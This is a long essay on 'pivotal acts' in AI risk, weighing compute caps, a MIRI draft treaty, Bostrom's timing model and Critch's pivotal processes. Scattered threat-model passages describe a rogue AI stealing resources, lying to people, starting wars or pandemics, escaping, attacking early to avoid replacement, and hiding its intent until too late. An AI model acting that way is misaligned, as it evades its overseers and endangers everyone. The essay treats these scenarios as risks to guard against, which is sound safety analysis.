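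The result is very different if most of the danger comes from one company. Suppose Birch adds a 20% risk every year, while the other nine projects add only 0.2% each. Closing Birch then raises the chance of surviving ten years from 9% to 84%, which is about as good as repainting eight aces. That makes it pivotal in the winning sense but not in the prevention sense, because the other nine can still build whatever they like. So one can't tell whether an act is pivotal from its description alone.

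A published alignment method could make many projects safe at once, but only those that use it. If eight of the ten projects adopt a method that works perfectly, the chance of surviving ten years rises to 67%. The chance of surviving fifty years is still only 13%, because the other two projects will have made a hundred attempts between them. Alder's alignment work took an extra year, and a company in Cedar's position would not accept that delay just because the instructions were free.

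In *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, describes a big success as an alignment method that works even on systems far more capable than people and is cheap enough for any company to use without falling behind. He thinks this is possible but unlikely to happen soon. Such a method would be very close to pivotal, but it could not stop someone who wants to cause a catastrophe, since an aligned AI does what its developers intend.

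Better computer security everywhere would make it harder for thieves to steal a powerful AI and harder for the AI itself to escape. Karnofsky thinks that a small number of very good security specialists could make a large difference, because a theft that takes months gives careful developers months of extra lead. But he doubts that security alone could put humanity in a very good position. The exception he mentions, which he calls somewhat far-fetched, is an environment so secure that it can hold misaligned AIs considerably more capable than people. Short of that, security is helpful but not pivotal, because Birch can build its own AI, without stealing one, and launch it on purpose.

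In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch imagines an "AI immune system" in which the whole internet, including satellites and household devices, becomes much more secure, and a network of emitters can disable a rogue AI's hardware with an electromagnetic pulse. The emitters matter most in this example, because they can end an attack that has already begun, while security only makes one more difficult. But somebody has to recognize the attack in time, and a superintelligence would have good reason to look harmless until it was too late.

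In the last case, many people have safe AI. Alder shares its system with governments, companies and the public, so thousands of aligned systems can resist Birch's AI when it goes wrong. This would certainly be helpful, but whether it is pivotal depends on how much harder it is to defend the world than to attack it.

The AI researcher Steven Byrnes thinks that an AI out of its makers' control would have advantages that a well-behaved one lacks. In a passage from his 2022 series on brain-like AGI, which the commenter Max Ra quotes, he says that the rogue AI can steal resources, manipulate people with lies, and start wars, pandemics and blackouts. It also doesn't need many different people to agree before it acts. Alder's AI, however clever, has to wait for permission from its operators, who may have to ask a government, which may have to ask its allies.

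Defenders also have more to get right. If there are fifty ways to cause a catastrophe, and the defenders have a 99% chance of blocking each one, they still have a 40% chance of missing at least one. Or suppose that a hundred rogue systems appear every year and the defenders have a 99.9% chance of stopping each one. Humanity then has a 90% chance of surviving a year and a 37% chance of surviving ten.

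There are reasons to expect the defenders to do better than this. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* argues that some misaligned AIs will probably attack before they are strong enough to win. An AI that expects its developers to replace it in a few months may prefer a small chance of taking over to none at all. Another may misjudge its own strength, or want something that doesn't require taking over the world. People could defeat these weak AIs and learn from their attacks, but this helps only if some of them attack before a stronger one does.

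Christiano and Bensinger have disagreed about this. Christiano wants aligned AIs to run factories, write software and manage armed forces about as well as unaligned ones could, so that people can hold their own against a smaller group that uses unaligned AI freely. Bensinger replied that equal capability isn't enough if attackers have the advantage. He thought that even if aligned systems were as powerful as the strongest unaligned ones, someone would have to use them for a pivotal act immediately or everyone would die. Christiano objected that one could say the same about terrorists, who also "just happen not to be able to" kill everyone. He expected attacks to get easier gradually, and states to respond with better defenses, laws and treaties.

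Karnofsky agrees with Christiano, though less firmly. He finds it plausible that a few misaligned AIs could cause a catastrophe in a world full of aligned ones, but he doesn't think it should be the default guess. Nobody has experience of such a conflict, and small differences in the defenders' success rate matter a lot. If they stop 99.99% of attacks instead of 99.9%, the chance of surviving ten years rises from 37% to 90%.

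### Is the line artificial?

Since the chance of survival can take any value, it may seem arbitrary to call only some improvements pivotal. An improvement that raises the chance from 50% to 51% is not pivotal, but forty such improvements raise it to 90% and together do what a pivotal act does.

In the discussion beneath Raemon's post *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, the critic who wanted people to stop using the term made a more general version of this point. As a comparison, the critic said that nuclear plants owe their safety mostly to many layers of defense rather than to heroics. The critic conceded that heroes can matter too. Firefighters might save a plant with emergency cooling, and a SWAT team could have prevented the Chernobyl disaster by storming the control room.

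Such heroics have happened. After the earthquake and tsunami of March 2011, operators at Fukushima Daini improvised and brought all four reactors to a safe shutdown. The plant was well built, which supports the critic, but it would not have been enough without the operators.

The critic also thought that the search for pivotal acts replaces a messy problem with a tidy but harder one. Stories about microscopic robots that destroy computer chips are satisfying to think up because they are so definite. The critic challenged readers to name any pivotal acts from the past three billion years, to show how strange the category is.

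Bensinger rejected the challenge, replying that AGI is a new kind of event whose effects depend on facts about computers and engineers, not on what usually happened before. He argued that the rule that heroes seldom matter may be true of most situations, but people can't use it to recognize an exception, and if AGI is one, those who rely on the rule will die. He saw no smooth way to a good future and thought people would need some new technology to stop AGI from spreading.

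He also did not accept that the tidy problem was harder. He thought it only looked harder because describing a definite series of events lets people see what might go wrong. In his view, people who worried about existential risk had mostly made the mistake of staying vague, which spared them from planning or facing unpleasant choices.

The critic complained that this was a caricature, because nobody had said that heroism never makes a difference, only that most safety comes from other things. The critic then drew two pictures of how the world might get from danger to safety, one with a smooth turn and one with a sudden jump, and asked whether Bensinger thought the smooth turn was impossible or only that it wouldn't happen without deliberate effort. The critic found the first claim very implausible and the second reasonable.

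A smooth turn might come from several forces that push developers in the right direction. An AI that does what people want is usually a better product, so companies have some reason to work on alignment anyway. Customs among engineers and a useful piece of theory may push the same way. The critic didn't claim that the commercial incentive would be enough by itself, but the forces together might become strong enough without any event that people would recognize as important at the time.

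The critic also worried that drawing one sharp line leads people to draw more. People who divide acts into pivotal and non-pivotal may start dividing AI systems into those strong enough for a pivotal act and those too weak for one. They may then divide tools for understanding AIs into those that work on weak systems and those that work on strong ones, until they treat hardly anything as a matter of degree. The critic was glad that someone was trying this approach, but expected it to fail and wanted many other people to try something else.

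Both of them seem partly right. The deck of cards has no natural point at which an improvement becomes pivotal, so where to draw the line is a matter of convenience. But the comparison with nuclear plants depends on having an operator who can put in all the layers and refuse to start the reactor until they work. Alder can do this for its own AI, but its layers don't protect against Birch's. The engineers' method would work for AI as a whole only if something made every developer adopt it.

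Even if progress is smooth, AI also has to become useful for reducing the danger before it becomes dangerous itself. Otherwise, people could watch the danger rise smoothly and still have no way to stop it.

### Lowering the risk step by step

Paul Christiano expects the useful systems to come first. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he calls the notion of a pivotal act with AI "misguided" and argues that aligned AI can greatly reduce the risk without any single act being pivotal. He says it can speed up alignment research. It can also demonstrate convincingly how dangerous unaligned AI would be, which may persuade people like Birch's managers. And it can use up what he calls "free energy", meaning the easy opportunities that an unaligned AI might use to grow explosively. If aligned systems have already fixed the insecure computers and taken the profitable work, a new unaligned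 AI will find it harder to gain wealth and power quickly.

He thinks the search for a single act leads to unrealistic stories about the future and about what AI companies should do. He expects that before any AI can easily overpower humanity with advanced technology, less capable ones will either have transformed research or have killed people in more boring ways. By the time AI can double the pace of AI research, it should also be able to speed up alignment research a great deal.

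In the same essay, Christiano agrees that AI systems have a good chance of permanently disempowering humanity, perhaps in a sudden coup, and that governments may respond uselessly. He also agrees that people will probably be able to build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so commercial pressure won't force them to solve it in time. This last point is a reason not to rely on the critic's steering forces.

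In *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*, Karnofsky makes a similar case by distinguishing a plan from a playbook. Someone who wants to start a company needs a plan, because a company won't appear if they do nothing. But he thinks humanity has some chance of surviving even if hardly anyone makes a special effort, so he prefers a set of plays, each of which helps a little if it goes fairly well and a lot if it goes very well. The plays are alignment research, standards and monitoring, computer security, and a successful but careful AI company. He is wary of the last, which could do enormous harm if its leaders were untrustworthy, and he discloses that his wife is the president of Anthropic.

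His account of standards shows how a small step might grow into something close to a pivotal act. A few companies voluntarily agree not to release an AI that could copy itself and survive on its own, unless they have strong evidence that it is secure and aligned. The rule is vague and easy to get around. But companies that refuse to sign begin to look bad and have trouble hiring, so more of them sign. Auditing compliance with the rule becomes a profession. When the government decides to regulate AI, it hires the auditors and copies their methods. The United States then enforces the standard on other countries, with sanctions or even cyberattacks. By this point, building a dangerous AI is still possible, but difficult and risky.

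It would be hard to say which of these steps was pivotal. The voluntary rule was only an input, and worldwide enforcement could come close to ending the acute risk period, but each step made the next one easier. An advocate of pivotal acts could reply that the last step is by far the hardest, and that the earlier ones don't guarantee that anyone will take it.

Whether small steps are enough also depends on how many there are and how soon they come. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% a year and each measure removes a tenth of whatever risk remains. If the measures work independently, n of them leave a yearly risk of

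20% × 0.9^n.

Twenty measures reduce it to 2.4%. The table shows the chance of survival if all the measures are in place from the start.

| Measures | Risk per year | Survival over 10 years | Survival over 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 11% | about 1 in 70,000 |
| 10 | 7.0% | 49% | 3% |
| 20 | 2.4% | 78% | 29% |
| 40 | 0.3% | 97% | 86% |

Over ten years, the first twenty measures raise the chance of survival from 11% to 78%. That is nearly as large as the change from 10% to 90% that Arbital counts as pivotal, although no single measure adds more than about four percentage points. Rejecting all twenty because none was pivotal would be a terrible mistake. Over fifty years, though, humanity will probably die even with all twenty. The problem is that people stopped at twenty, since twenty more measures would raise the chance of surviving fifty years to 86%.

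People are unlikely to have all the measures ready on the first day. If the first year carries the full 20% risk and people add one measure every year after that, the chance of survival levels off at 12%, because most of the danger comes before the measures have had time to accumulate. With five new measures a year, it levels off at 59%. In both cases the danger ends without a pivotal act, but someone who expects superintelligence within a few years has good reason to doubt that enough measures will arrive in time.

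The calculation also assumes every measure works against every kind of danger. Suppose a tenth of the original risk, or two percentage points a year, comes from an AI capable enough to get past all the measures. With twenty measures, the total risk is 4.2% a year, and humanity's chance of surviving fifty years is only 12%. Even an unlimited number of measures would leave the risk at 2% a year and the chance of surviving fifty years at 36%. MIRI expects so little from adding measures because it believes most of the danger is of this kind. Christiano expects weaker AIs to help people prepare for stronger ones, so he thinks a much smaller part of the danger is beyond the reach of any measure.

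Raemon, who had started the discussion, took a position between Bensinger and the critic. He thought it plausible that nobody needs a single all-or-nothing act. But humanity does have to leave the acute risk period, he argued, so a plan should be able to achieve that either alone or together with other plans. By this standard, twenty measures are not yet a plan, though they could be half of one. The critic agreed that it was worth asking what safe outcome a plan implies, but still rejected the assumption that many small changes generally don't add up.

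## How long the effect must last

A plan that gets humanity out of the acute risk period also has to keep it out, at least until something better is ready. People who discuss pivotal acts leave out this part of the definition more often than any other. Someone who calls a three-year delay pivotal has usually thought hard about how to stop Birch, but much less about what happens after the three years end.

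### When a delay is enough

A commenter under Raemon's post said that a delay can be enough if it comes with a plan. Suppose someone has a plan that will save humanity if, and only if, everyone survives for six years after the first AGI. An act that secures those six years makes the plan succeed, so it counts as pivotal. Without such a plan, a delay counts only if people can extend it for as long as they need, for instance until they have solved alignment for a sovereign AI.

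With the right plan, even a very short delay might be enough. Suppose Alder's AI can block its rivals for only a month, but can also upload the fifty researchers from Yudkowsky's example. At 10,000 times normal speed, each of them gets more than 800 years to work on alignment in that month. A worldwide inspectorate that can find and close any unsafe project creates a delay that people can extend, because the inspectors can stay for ten years or two hundred. Destroying every chip factory meets neither condition, because people would eventually rebuild the factories and the idea includes no plan for using the time until then.

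The commenter preferred delays that people can extend, and thought that every pivotal act they had seen Yudkowsky propose allowed this. A fixed delay works only if someone does something very new within a set number of years, and predictions that this will happen often fail. Suppose researchers have a 10% chance of solving alignment in any given year. A six-year delay then gives them a 47% chance of finishing in time, and a twenty-year delay gives them 88%. With an extendable delay they would almost certainly finish eventually, provided the barrier holds. If the barrier has a 3% chance of collapsing each year, the chance that they finish before it collapses is roughly 10/(10 + 3), or 77%. The deck of cards example uses the same formula, with the red ace as a solution and the black ace as a collapse.

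### What wears a barrier down

Most plans for holding back AI limit computing power, because training the most capable models takes thousands of expensive, specialized chips. The limit starts out well below what a dangerous AI would need. But researchers keep finding ways to train an equally capable AI with less computing, so the need falls towards the limit and eventually drops below it. If the limit is M times lower than today's need, and the need falls by a factor of a each year, the limit holds for

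ln M / ln a years.

With a limit 100 times below today's need and a threefold fall each year, this comes to about 4.2 years.

The threefold figure was the usual estimate for some time. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates from different sources, all between about threefold and fourfold a year. More recent estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates sixfold, or ninefold among the most efficient models. The best current estimate is probably the figure of about tenfold in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. Its author calls the evidence shoddy and acknowledges that his estimate could easily change. AI companies often don't reveal how much computing power they used, and models become too capable for the standard tests before anyone can measure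 a long trend.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* has the highest estimate, at which the computing needed to reach a given capability halves every two months. A reader of the forum version objected that most of this result came from a few models, such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used extra computing to make up for inefficient methods. The reader granted that later developers can match such a model with far less computing. The first dangerous AI may also be inefficient, in which case a limit set 100 times below its needs would fail sooner than the average rate of progress suggests.

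| Yearly fall in the computing needed | Where the figure comes from | How long a hundredfold margin lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | Low end of Epoch AI's range | 6.6 years |
| 3× | Older estimates | 4.2 years |
| 6× | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 2.6 years |
| 10× | Epoch AI's best guess | 2.0 years |
| 50× | High end of Epoch AI's range | 1.2 years |
| 60× | MIRI's estimate | 1.1 years |

A stricter limit helps surprisingly little. At tenfold a year, making it ten times lower adds only one year.

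However, a cap on computing might itself slow the erosion. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 may have come from two changes that save more computing at larger scales. One was the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. If developers can't train at a large scale, they gain less from such changes. But Epoch AI's author thinks better data also explains a lot of the progress, and a cap on computing wouldn't stop people from improving their data.

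Chips also get cheaper, so that each year a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing as the year before, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Together with tenfold yearly progress in methods, this would cut the price of a $100 million training run to about $600,000 in two years, which is low enough that Birch's employees could do the run without the company.

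In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) lists fifteen ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. (This is Peter Barnett of MIRI, not the Barnett who co-wrote *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*.) He rates five of them as almost impossible to reverse, including the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model and progress in algorithms, which researchers can't be made to forget. Others are easier to undo. For example, a government that refuses inspections this year may accept them next year.

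Hidden projects are harder to prevent once chips have spread. Smugglers leave no sales records, and a government that expects a ban may stockpile chips beforehand. Even if inspectors find 99% of the world's chips, the remaining 1% could be enough for a large training run. Developers may also learn to train one model across many small sites that each look harmless.

A limit on training does not stop someone who steals a trained model. It may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train a leading model, but only a few to run it. The largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Even if the developer deletes a dangerous model, other countries cannot know whether someone kept a copy. Barnett therefore thinks governments should prevent such models from being created instead of trying to contain them afterwards.

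Governments also change. Suppose a ban depends on two countries, and each has a 2% chance every year of getting leaders who abandon it. The chance that both countries keep to it for twenty years is about 45%.

### A treaty without an end date

MIRI researchers tried to deal with all of these problems in a draft treaty published in November 2025. People dispute whether a treaty counts as an "act", but this one details what a lasting barrier might require. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would eventually include nearly every country. The researchers estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only those two countries paused, without enforcing the ban elsewhere, someone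 else would probably catch up in a couple of years.

The treaty measures training in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single steps of arithmetic. It bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. Smaller runs need no permission. Developers may not use more than 10^23 FLOP to train an existing model further, but everyone can keep using the models they already have.

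Within 120 days, each country must also move every large group of AI chips into facilities that inspectors can monitor. "Large" means more than sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips or the equivalent. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and their owner could secretly break the lower limit of 10^22 FLOP in about a week, but would need about two years to break the upper limit of 10^24.

Nobody knows how much computing a dangerous AI would take. Suppose it takes 10^26 FLOP today, which is 100 times the upper limit. If methods keep improving tenfold a year, the requirement will fall to the limit in two years and to 10^22 FLOP in four, when anyone with sixteen chips could train a dangerous AI in a week. With threefold yearly progress, which Scher and colleagues assume, it will fall to those levels in 4.2 and 8.4 years. Sudden jumps are also possible. They cite an estimate that the transformer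 alone cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven.

The draft partly addresses this by letting its technical body lower the limits. In an emergency the body's director can do so at once, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the United States and China both approve it. The body also tests models from the permitted range to see whether the same amount of computing has started to produce more capable AI. The limits can't be lowered forever, because they would eventually cover ordinary home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those, and think it would be wrong to try.

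They therefore want to ban the research itself. The ban would cover better ways of training general-purpose AI, methods for spreading training over many sites, and the design of more efficient AI chips. Work on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, could continue. They dislike restricting research but see no alternative, and a simple calculation supports their view. If the ban slowed progress from tenfold a year to 1.2-fold, a hundredfold margin would last 25 years instead of two.

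Chips would be the easiest thing for inspectors to track. One company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced ones, and only ASML makes the machines that print their finest patterns. Inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a declared data center, then check what it does there with cameras, power meters and repeat runs of the owner's declared work. If they couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. Existing chips are harder to find. Scher and colleagues think governments can easily locate a site with 100,000 chips and can probably locate one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and think it may be quite difficult below 100. If the research ban failed and research cut the number of chips needed tenfold each year, a project that needs 100,000 chips today would need only 100 in three years, and the search for chips would soon fail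 too.

To enforce the research ban, officials would interview AI researchers, keep track of where they work and place auditors in the riskiest organizations. This may be feasible because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential. Informants would get legal protection and asylum. Either leading country could request an inspection of a suspicious site, but both would have to agree to it, and the host would then have 24 hours to admit the inspectors. The proposal acknowledges that these measures might miss a few people working on an entirely different approach to AI with ordinary computers.

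The treaty has no end date, so people can extend the delay. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting it when alignment researchers have spent years successfully solving alignment problems and experts agree on how to align a superintelligence. They would also want strong controls on misuse and a cautious AI project that the whole world can monitor. They think meeting these conditions could take decades. A five-year delay might reduce the risk substantially, but it might not be enough.

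The treaty could also end because a member leaves. A country would have to give a year's notice and, before leaving, hand over or disable its large groups of chips and its chipmaking equipment. If it then tried to build a superintelligence, the others could use sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military force. Past arms treaties are not very encouraging. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept its weapons program despite sanctions. The 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles had no end date either, but the United States withdrew in 2019, citing Russian violations. Scher and colleagues also imagine leaders so afraid of a secret project elsewhere that they abandon the agreement and build a superintelligence themselves.

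The authors believed the treaty would work technically if governments adopted it at once, though they saw no political will to do so. Their judgement depended on the AI of August 2025, which did not seem capable enough to speed up AI research very much. METR has since tentatively attributed most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic to help from AI. A treaty signed in December 2026 would therefore probably have to control the use of existing models as well as the training of new ones. Barnett warns that controlling use may be prohibitively difficult, because a few chips in a cupboard may be enough to run a model.

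### Hurry on the inside

Even a barrier that kept out every rival forever might not give people much time. Thomas Cederborg argues that whoever controls the surviving AI may face "internal time pressure" from their own side.

In one of Cederborg's scenarios, Dave launches a limited AI with the approval of the UN Security Council. The AI permanently shuts down all unauthorized AI projects, one of which would almost certainly have killed everyone. It also ensures that when people build a sovereign AI, the sovereign will have exactly the goal they chose. But internal pressure forces them to launch the sovereign very soon, so the worldwide electorate that has to pick the goal has hardly any time to study the candidate goals.

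All the candidates are good except one, which Cederborg calls VarAI. It would rescale everyone's preferences so that they vary equally, then try to maximize their total satisfaction. Nobody has noticed that this fair-sounding method would lead VarAI to build a successor that gently works to reduce both suffering and the number of people. Many people would live happily for centuries, but after pleasant conversations with the AI, few would want to live for thousands of years. Humanity would die out over a few dozen generations without anyone minding. The planners have given one idealized human mind the power to veto the launch, but that mind is too anxious to object.

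Cederborg deliberately made the scenario optimistic to show that there can be too little time even when nearly everything else has gone right. Cederborg concludes that people should start studying now which goals would be safe to give a sovereign AI, instead of counting on having time later.

The replies to Cederborg's original post were mostly about the word "pivotal", but one reader remarked that people may be unable to know in advance whether an act will be pivotal. Dave's launch is an example, since its long-run effect depends on a vote that hasn't happened yet. The launch is pivotal in the winning sense because it greatly improves humanity's odds, but not in the prevention sense while the voters can still choose VarAI.

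The rule about temporary delays is more useful here than the argument over the word. Dave's barrier is permanent, but the delay lasts only until the people behind it stop waiting. A plan that needs ten years will fail if they lose patience after one, even if they have dealt well with Birch.

This scenario assumes the pressure exists, and several causes are plausible. Leaders may want to finish before an election, or may fear that their successors will choose a worse goal. People who are old or ill may not live to see the result if everyone else insists on waiting.

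### The cost of waiting

About 170,000 people die every day, and an aligned superintelligence might be able to prevent most of those deaths. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) therefore compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, rather than to Russian roulette. Such surgery may be worth a large risk, and waiting for a better surgeon makes sense only if the patient is likely to survive the wait.

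His analysis counts only the interests of people who are already alive. He assumes that they have 40 more years to live on average. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. If launching it carries a probability x of killing everyone immediately, launching now is better than never launching as long as

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be one in three.

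The choice is rarely between now and never, so Bostrom's main model asks how long to wait. Call the present death rate m₀, which is 1/40 a year, and the death rate after a successful launch m₁, which is 1/1,400. The risk from launching starts at p₀ and falls at a continuous rate r as safety research advances. Each year of waiting makes the launch safer, but some people die before it happens. The two effects balance when the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), so the best time to launch is

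t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)].

If this is negative, the model recommends launching at once. For an initial risk of 50%, the formula gives these results:

| Yearly reduction in the risk | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 20% | 7.3 years | 10% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

A long wait isn't worthwhile if research is very slow, because it achieves too little to justify the deaths in the meantime, or if research is very fast, because the work is soon done. Someone closer to MIRI's view, who puts the initial risk at 99% and expects it to fall by only 1% a year, should wait about 36 years.

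Bostrom also varies his assumptions. If people care 3% less about each later year of life, the wait of 8.8 years grows to about 15. If life after the launch is much better than life today, the wait usually shrinks. A cure for ageing that didn't require superintelligence could justify waiting for decades, because most people would still be alive at the end.

He also expects safety research to go fastest just after someone has built an AGI and before they put it to general use, since researchers can then test the real system. The best pause in this version often comes at that point and lasts from a few months to a few years. Bostrom's motto for this is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Someone who replied to Raemon in 2022 similarly expected alignment to become much easier once people knew what AGI looked like, though not easy enough to solve within the six-month lead they thought OpenAI had.

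The model ignores everyone who might live in the future, as Bostrom himself says. In a note to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he stresses that people must weigh other important factors before deciding which timing is best overall. Anyone who cares about the next billion years would accept a much longer wait to reduce the risk from 32% to 1%.

A critic objected to the model even on its own terms. In a footnote, Bostrom allows readers to treat the risk as the expected share of the population that a launch would kill. A launch with a 32% chance of killing everyone is then equivalent to one that is certain to kill 32% of people so that the rest can live longer. The critic found the second plainly horrible, and most people would probably agree. The model adds up years of life but doesn't account for whether anyone has the right to gamble with other people's lives.

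Even the modest waits in the table are hard to secure. If progress cuts the computing needed tenfold each year, a fixed limit on computing would have to start about 630 million times below what is needed today to hold for 8.8 years. Alder could pause on its own for as long as its lead lasted, and Bostrom finds such a pause relatively attractive because it needs no new authority and ends by itself. But he thinks the leading developers are at most a few months ahead of their rivals.

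A larger pause could do harm if governments design it badly. It might come too early, so that people decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it matters. The work might move to less careful countries, or to militaries if the rules exempt national security. A powerful enforcement agency might push the world towards totalitarianism. Governments might also stop large training runs while research on algorithms continues. If that research made algorithms ten times more efficient each year, then after two years developers could do with one chip what once took a hundred, and AI capabilities would jump when the pause ended. The MIRI draft would ban this research too, which would prevent the jump if the ban worked.

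Bostrom also worries that a pause might never end. When the launch date comes, leaders may decide to wait a little longer, and their successors may do the same. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China must both agree to any change, so either could keep the ban in place indefinitely. This protects against a reckless government lifting the ban too soon, but it would also let an overcautious one block an aligned superintelligence forever, which MIRI itself would consider an enormous tragedy.

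## Whether a pivotal act needs a single actor, an AI or force

A treaty that needs both Washington and Beijing is very different from what many people imagine when they hear "pivotal act", which is one company building an aligned AGI and using it to shut down every other AGI project by force. Andrew Critch's *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022) argues against this plan. Critch had heard dozens of people argue for it. Some may have been joking, but at least a dozen turned out to be serious when he pressed them.

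Neither Yudkowsky's definition of a pivotal act nor the prevention sense requires a single actor, an AI or force. Yudkowsky's definition requires only a large positive difference a billion years later. But his best-known example, "burn all GPUs", includes all three. GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the chips that most developers use to train AI. In the example, an AGI builds microscopic machines that find and destroy every GPU in the world. Anyone who learned the term from this example could easily mistake its details for part of the meaning.

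### One actor or many

Critch defines a pivotal act as one large change made by a single agent-like entity, which could be a person, an institution or an AI. He calls the resulting state of the world, in which humanity is safe, a "pivotal outcome". People could also reach it through a "pivotal process", in which many institutions each do part of the work.

*Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* illustrates the difference with an "AI immune system" of secure computers and hardware-disabling emitters. It assumes for the sake of argument that this system would make humanity safe, and compares two ways of building it, which could use identical equipment. Building it would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed the whole system on the world, but a pivotal process if some companies designed the emitters and various governments installed them on their own territory.

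Critch prefers a process partly because a plan for a pivotal act can do harm years before anyone carries it out. If Alder intends to destroy Birch's computers once its own AGI is ready, it has to hire people who are willing to do that. Some of them will eventually change jobs, and Birch will hear about the plan. Birch's staff may then fear being hurt if the attack goes wrong, and they will probably hurry to finish their own AGI first. Alder's managers would also have reason to worry, because employees who are willing to destroy Birch's computers for the greater good might steal Alder's AGI if their idea of the greater good differs from the company's.

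He accepts most of the reasoning behind the plan. He agrees that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if the world lets other projects continue after the first safe AGI, one of them probably will. But he denies that the first developer therefore has to stop the others itself. Before Alder has an AGI, it will probably have other systems with surprising abilities. It can demonstrate these abilities to influential people outside the industry who had not believed they were possible, and those people can help regulate AI.

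One reader replied that a company's intentions hardly matter, because anyone who has an aligned AGI can ask it whether to act alone or with others, and should expect good advice. But this doesn't remove the harm that worries Critch, because Birch's managers would have to trust, years in advance, that an AGI they had never seen would tell Alder to leave them alone.

Yudkowsky objected that the immune system would need coercion too. He asked what would happen to countries that refused to let anyone monitor their computers, and whether the "world global dictatorship" running the emitters would stay friendly to its citizens. He had chosen the phrase "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening such plans are. He thought that Critch's plan sounded less frightening because it was vague, and that nobody could tell whether it really was until Critch filled in the details.

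Some of the other replies filled in details that made the plan look less mild. A reader who had spent a career on hardware and software systems suspected that the emitters would need explosives, so the network would in effect fire missiles at computers. If a rogue AI seemed to be running in China or Russia, a system based in the United States would have to attack a foreign country, possibly over a false alarm. Another reader pointed out how hard it would be to avoid false alarms. Making the detector less sensitive would spare harmless computers but let it miss rogue AIs. An accurate detector would need constant updates to keep up with new kinds of AI, and a rogue AI could attack the people who write the updates.

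Yudkowsky was right that the immune system needs coercion, but this doesn't show that it needs a single actor. Critch had never ruled out coercion. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* he wrote that humanity should develop the means to destroy hardware in an emergency, for instance if an irresponsible country is building AGI unsafely. He opposed AGI companies planning to do it, and it matters a great deal who does it, even when the act is the same.

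Bensinger raised a different problem, which is that every extra participant adds another way for the plan to fail. If twelve countries must each install their part of the system, and each has a 95% chance of doing so properly, the chance that all twelve succeed is only 54%. Bensinger also thought that long plans with many participants make mistakes harder to spot, and that committees might slow down a careful project until a careless one overtook it. He compared this to the early months of COVID-19, when American regulators held back tests. This reduced the harm from bad tests, but the lack of testing did much more harm.

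Critch could answer that the twelve countries' plan would do less harm than Alder's if it partly failed. If three of the countries drop out, the other nine still have more secure computers and can try again. But if half of Alder's attack on the world's data centers fails, Alder may have started a war.

Nobody in this discussion had good evidence about which approach would work. Bensinger estimated a roughly 2–5% chance that, if anything saves the future, it will be a process. A reader on the other side gave the same range for acts that someone plans as pivotal acts. Bensinger proposed that each side keep discussing the other's approach in public. He objected to treating pivotal acts as villainous, because even someone who sees only a 10% chance that humanity will need one should want people to have thought about it beforehand.

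The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy thinks the idea of a pivotal act makes more sense if AI improves very suddenly. One developer would then have an enormously powerful AI while nobody else was close, and how that developer used it would decide the future. The leading companies had models of similar capability in late 2026, so this scenario fits less well, though a sudden advance could still put one of them far ahead.

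### Is a treaty an act?

Scher and colleagues drafted their treaty for nearly every country to sign. By Critch's definition, the treaty would be a process unless the whole coalition counts as an agent.

According to Mayer, a pivotal act can consist of many steps. When a reader of *Pivotal Acts might Not be What You Think they are* complained that the term suggests a single action, Mayer replied that anything can be a single action if you give it a name. If a plan consists of doing X, then Y, then Z, you can call the whole sequence ω and say that you are doing ω. "Upload a human" is already a name for thousands of steps over many years. Mayer cares that the plan has a very high probability of saving humanity, not that it happens all at once.

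This is logically correct, but it makes the word "act" almost meaningless, because one can relabel any stretch of history as an act in the same way. A reader of Critch's post imagined someone whose comment on LessWrong shifts the debate and, after many further steps, leads to a solution to alignment. The comment seems to be a pivotal act in the billion-year sense, although not even its author could have known. It isn't one in Critch's sense, because it would not have been sufficient without what other people did afterwards.

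A more useful question is how many participants a plan can lose and still work. The treaty could probably work without Portugal, but without the United States or China it would hardly restrain anyone for long. It is therefore closer to a joint act by two governments than the long list of signatures suggests. Those two governments would not need to attack anyone by surprise, so most of Critch's worries about a company acting alone would not apply to them.

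### Could people do it without an AI?

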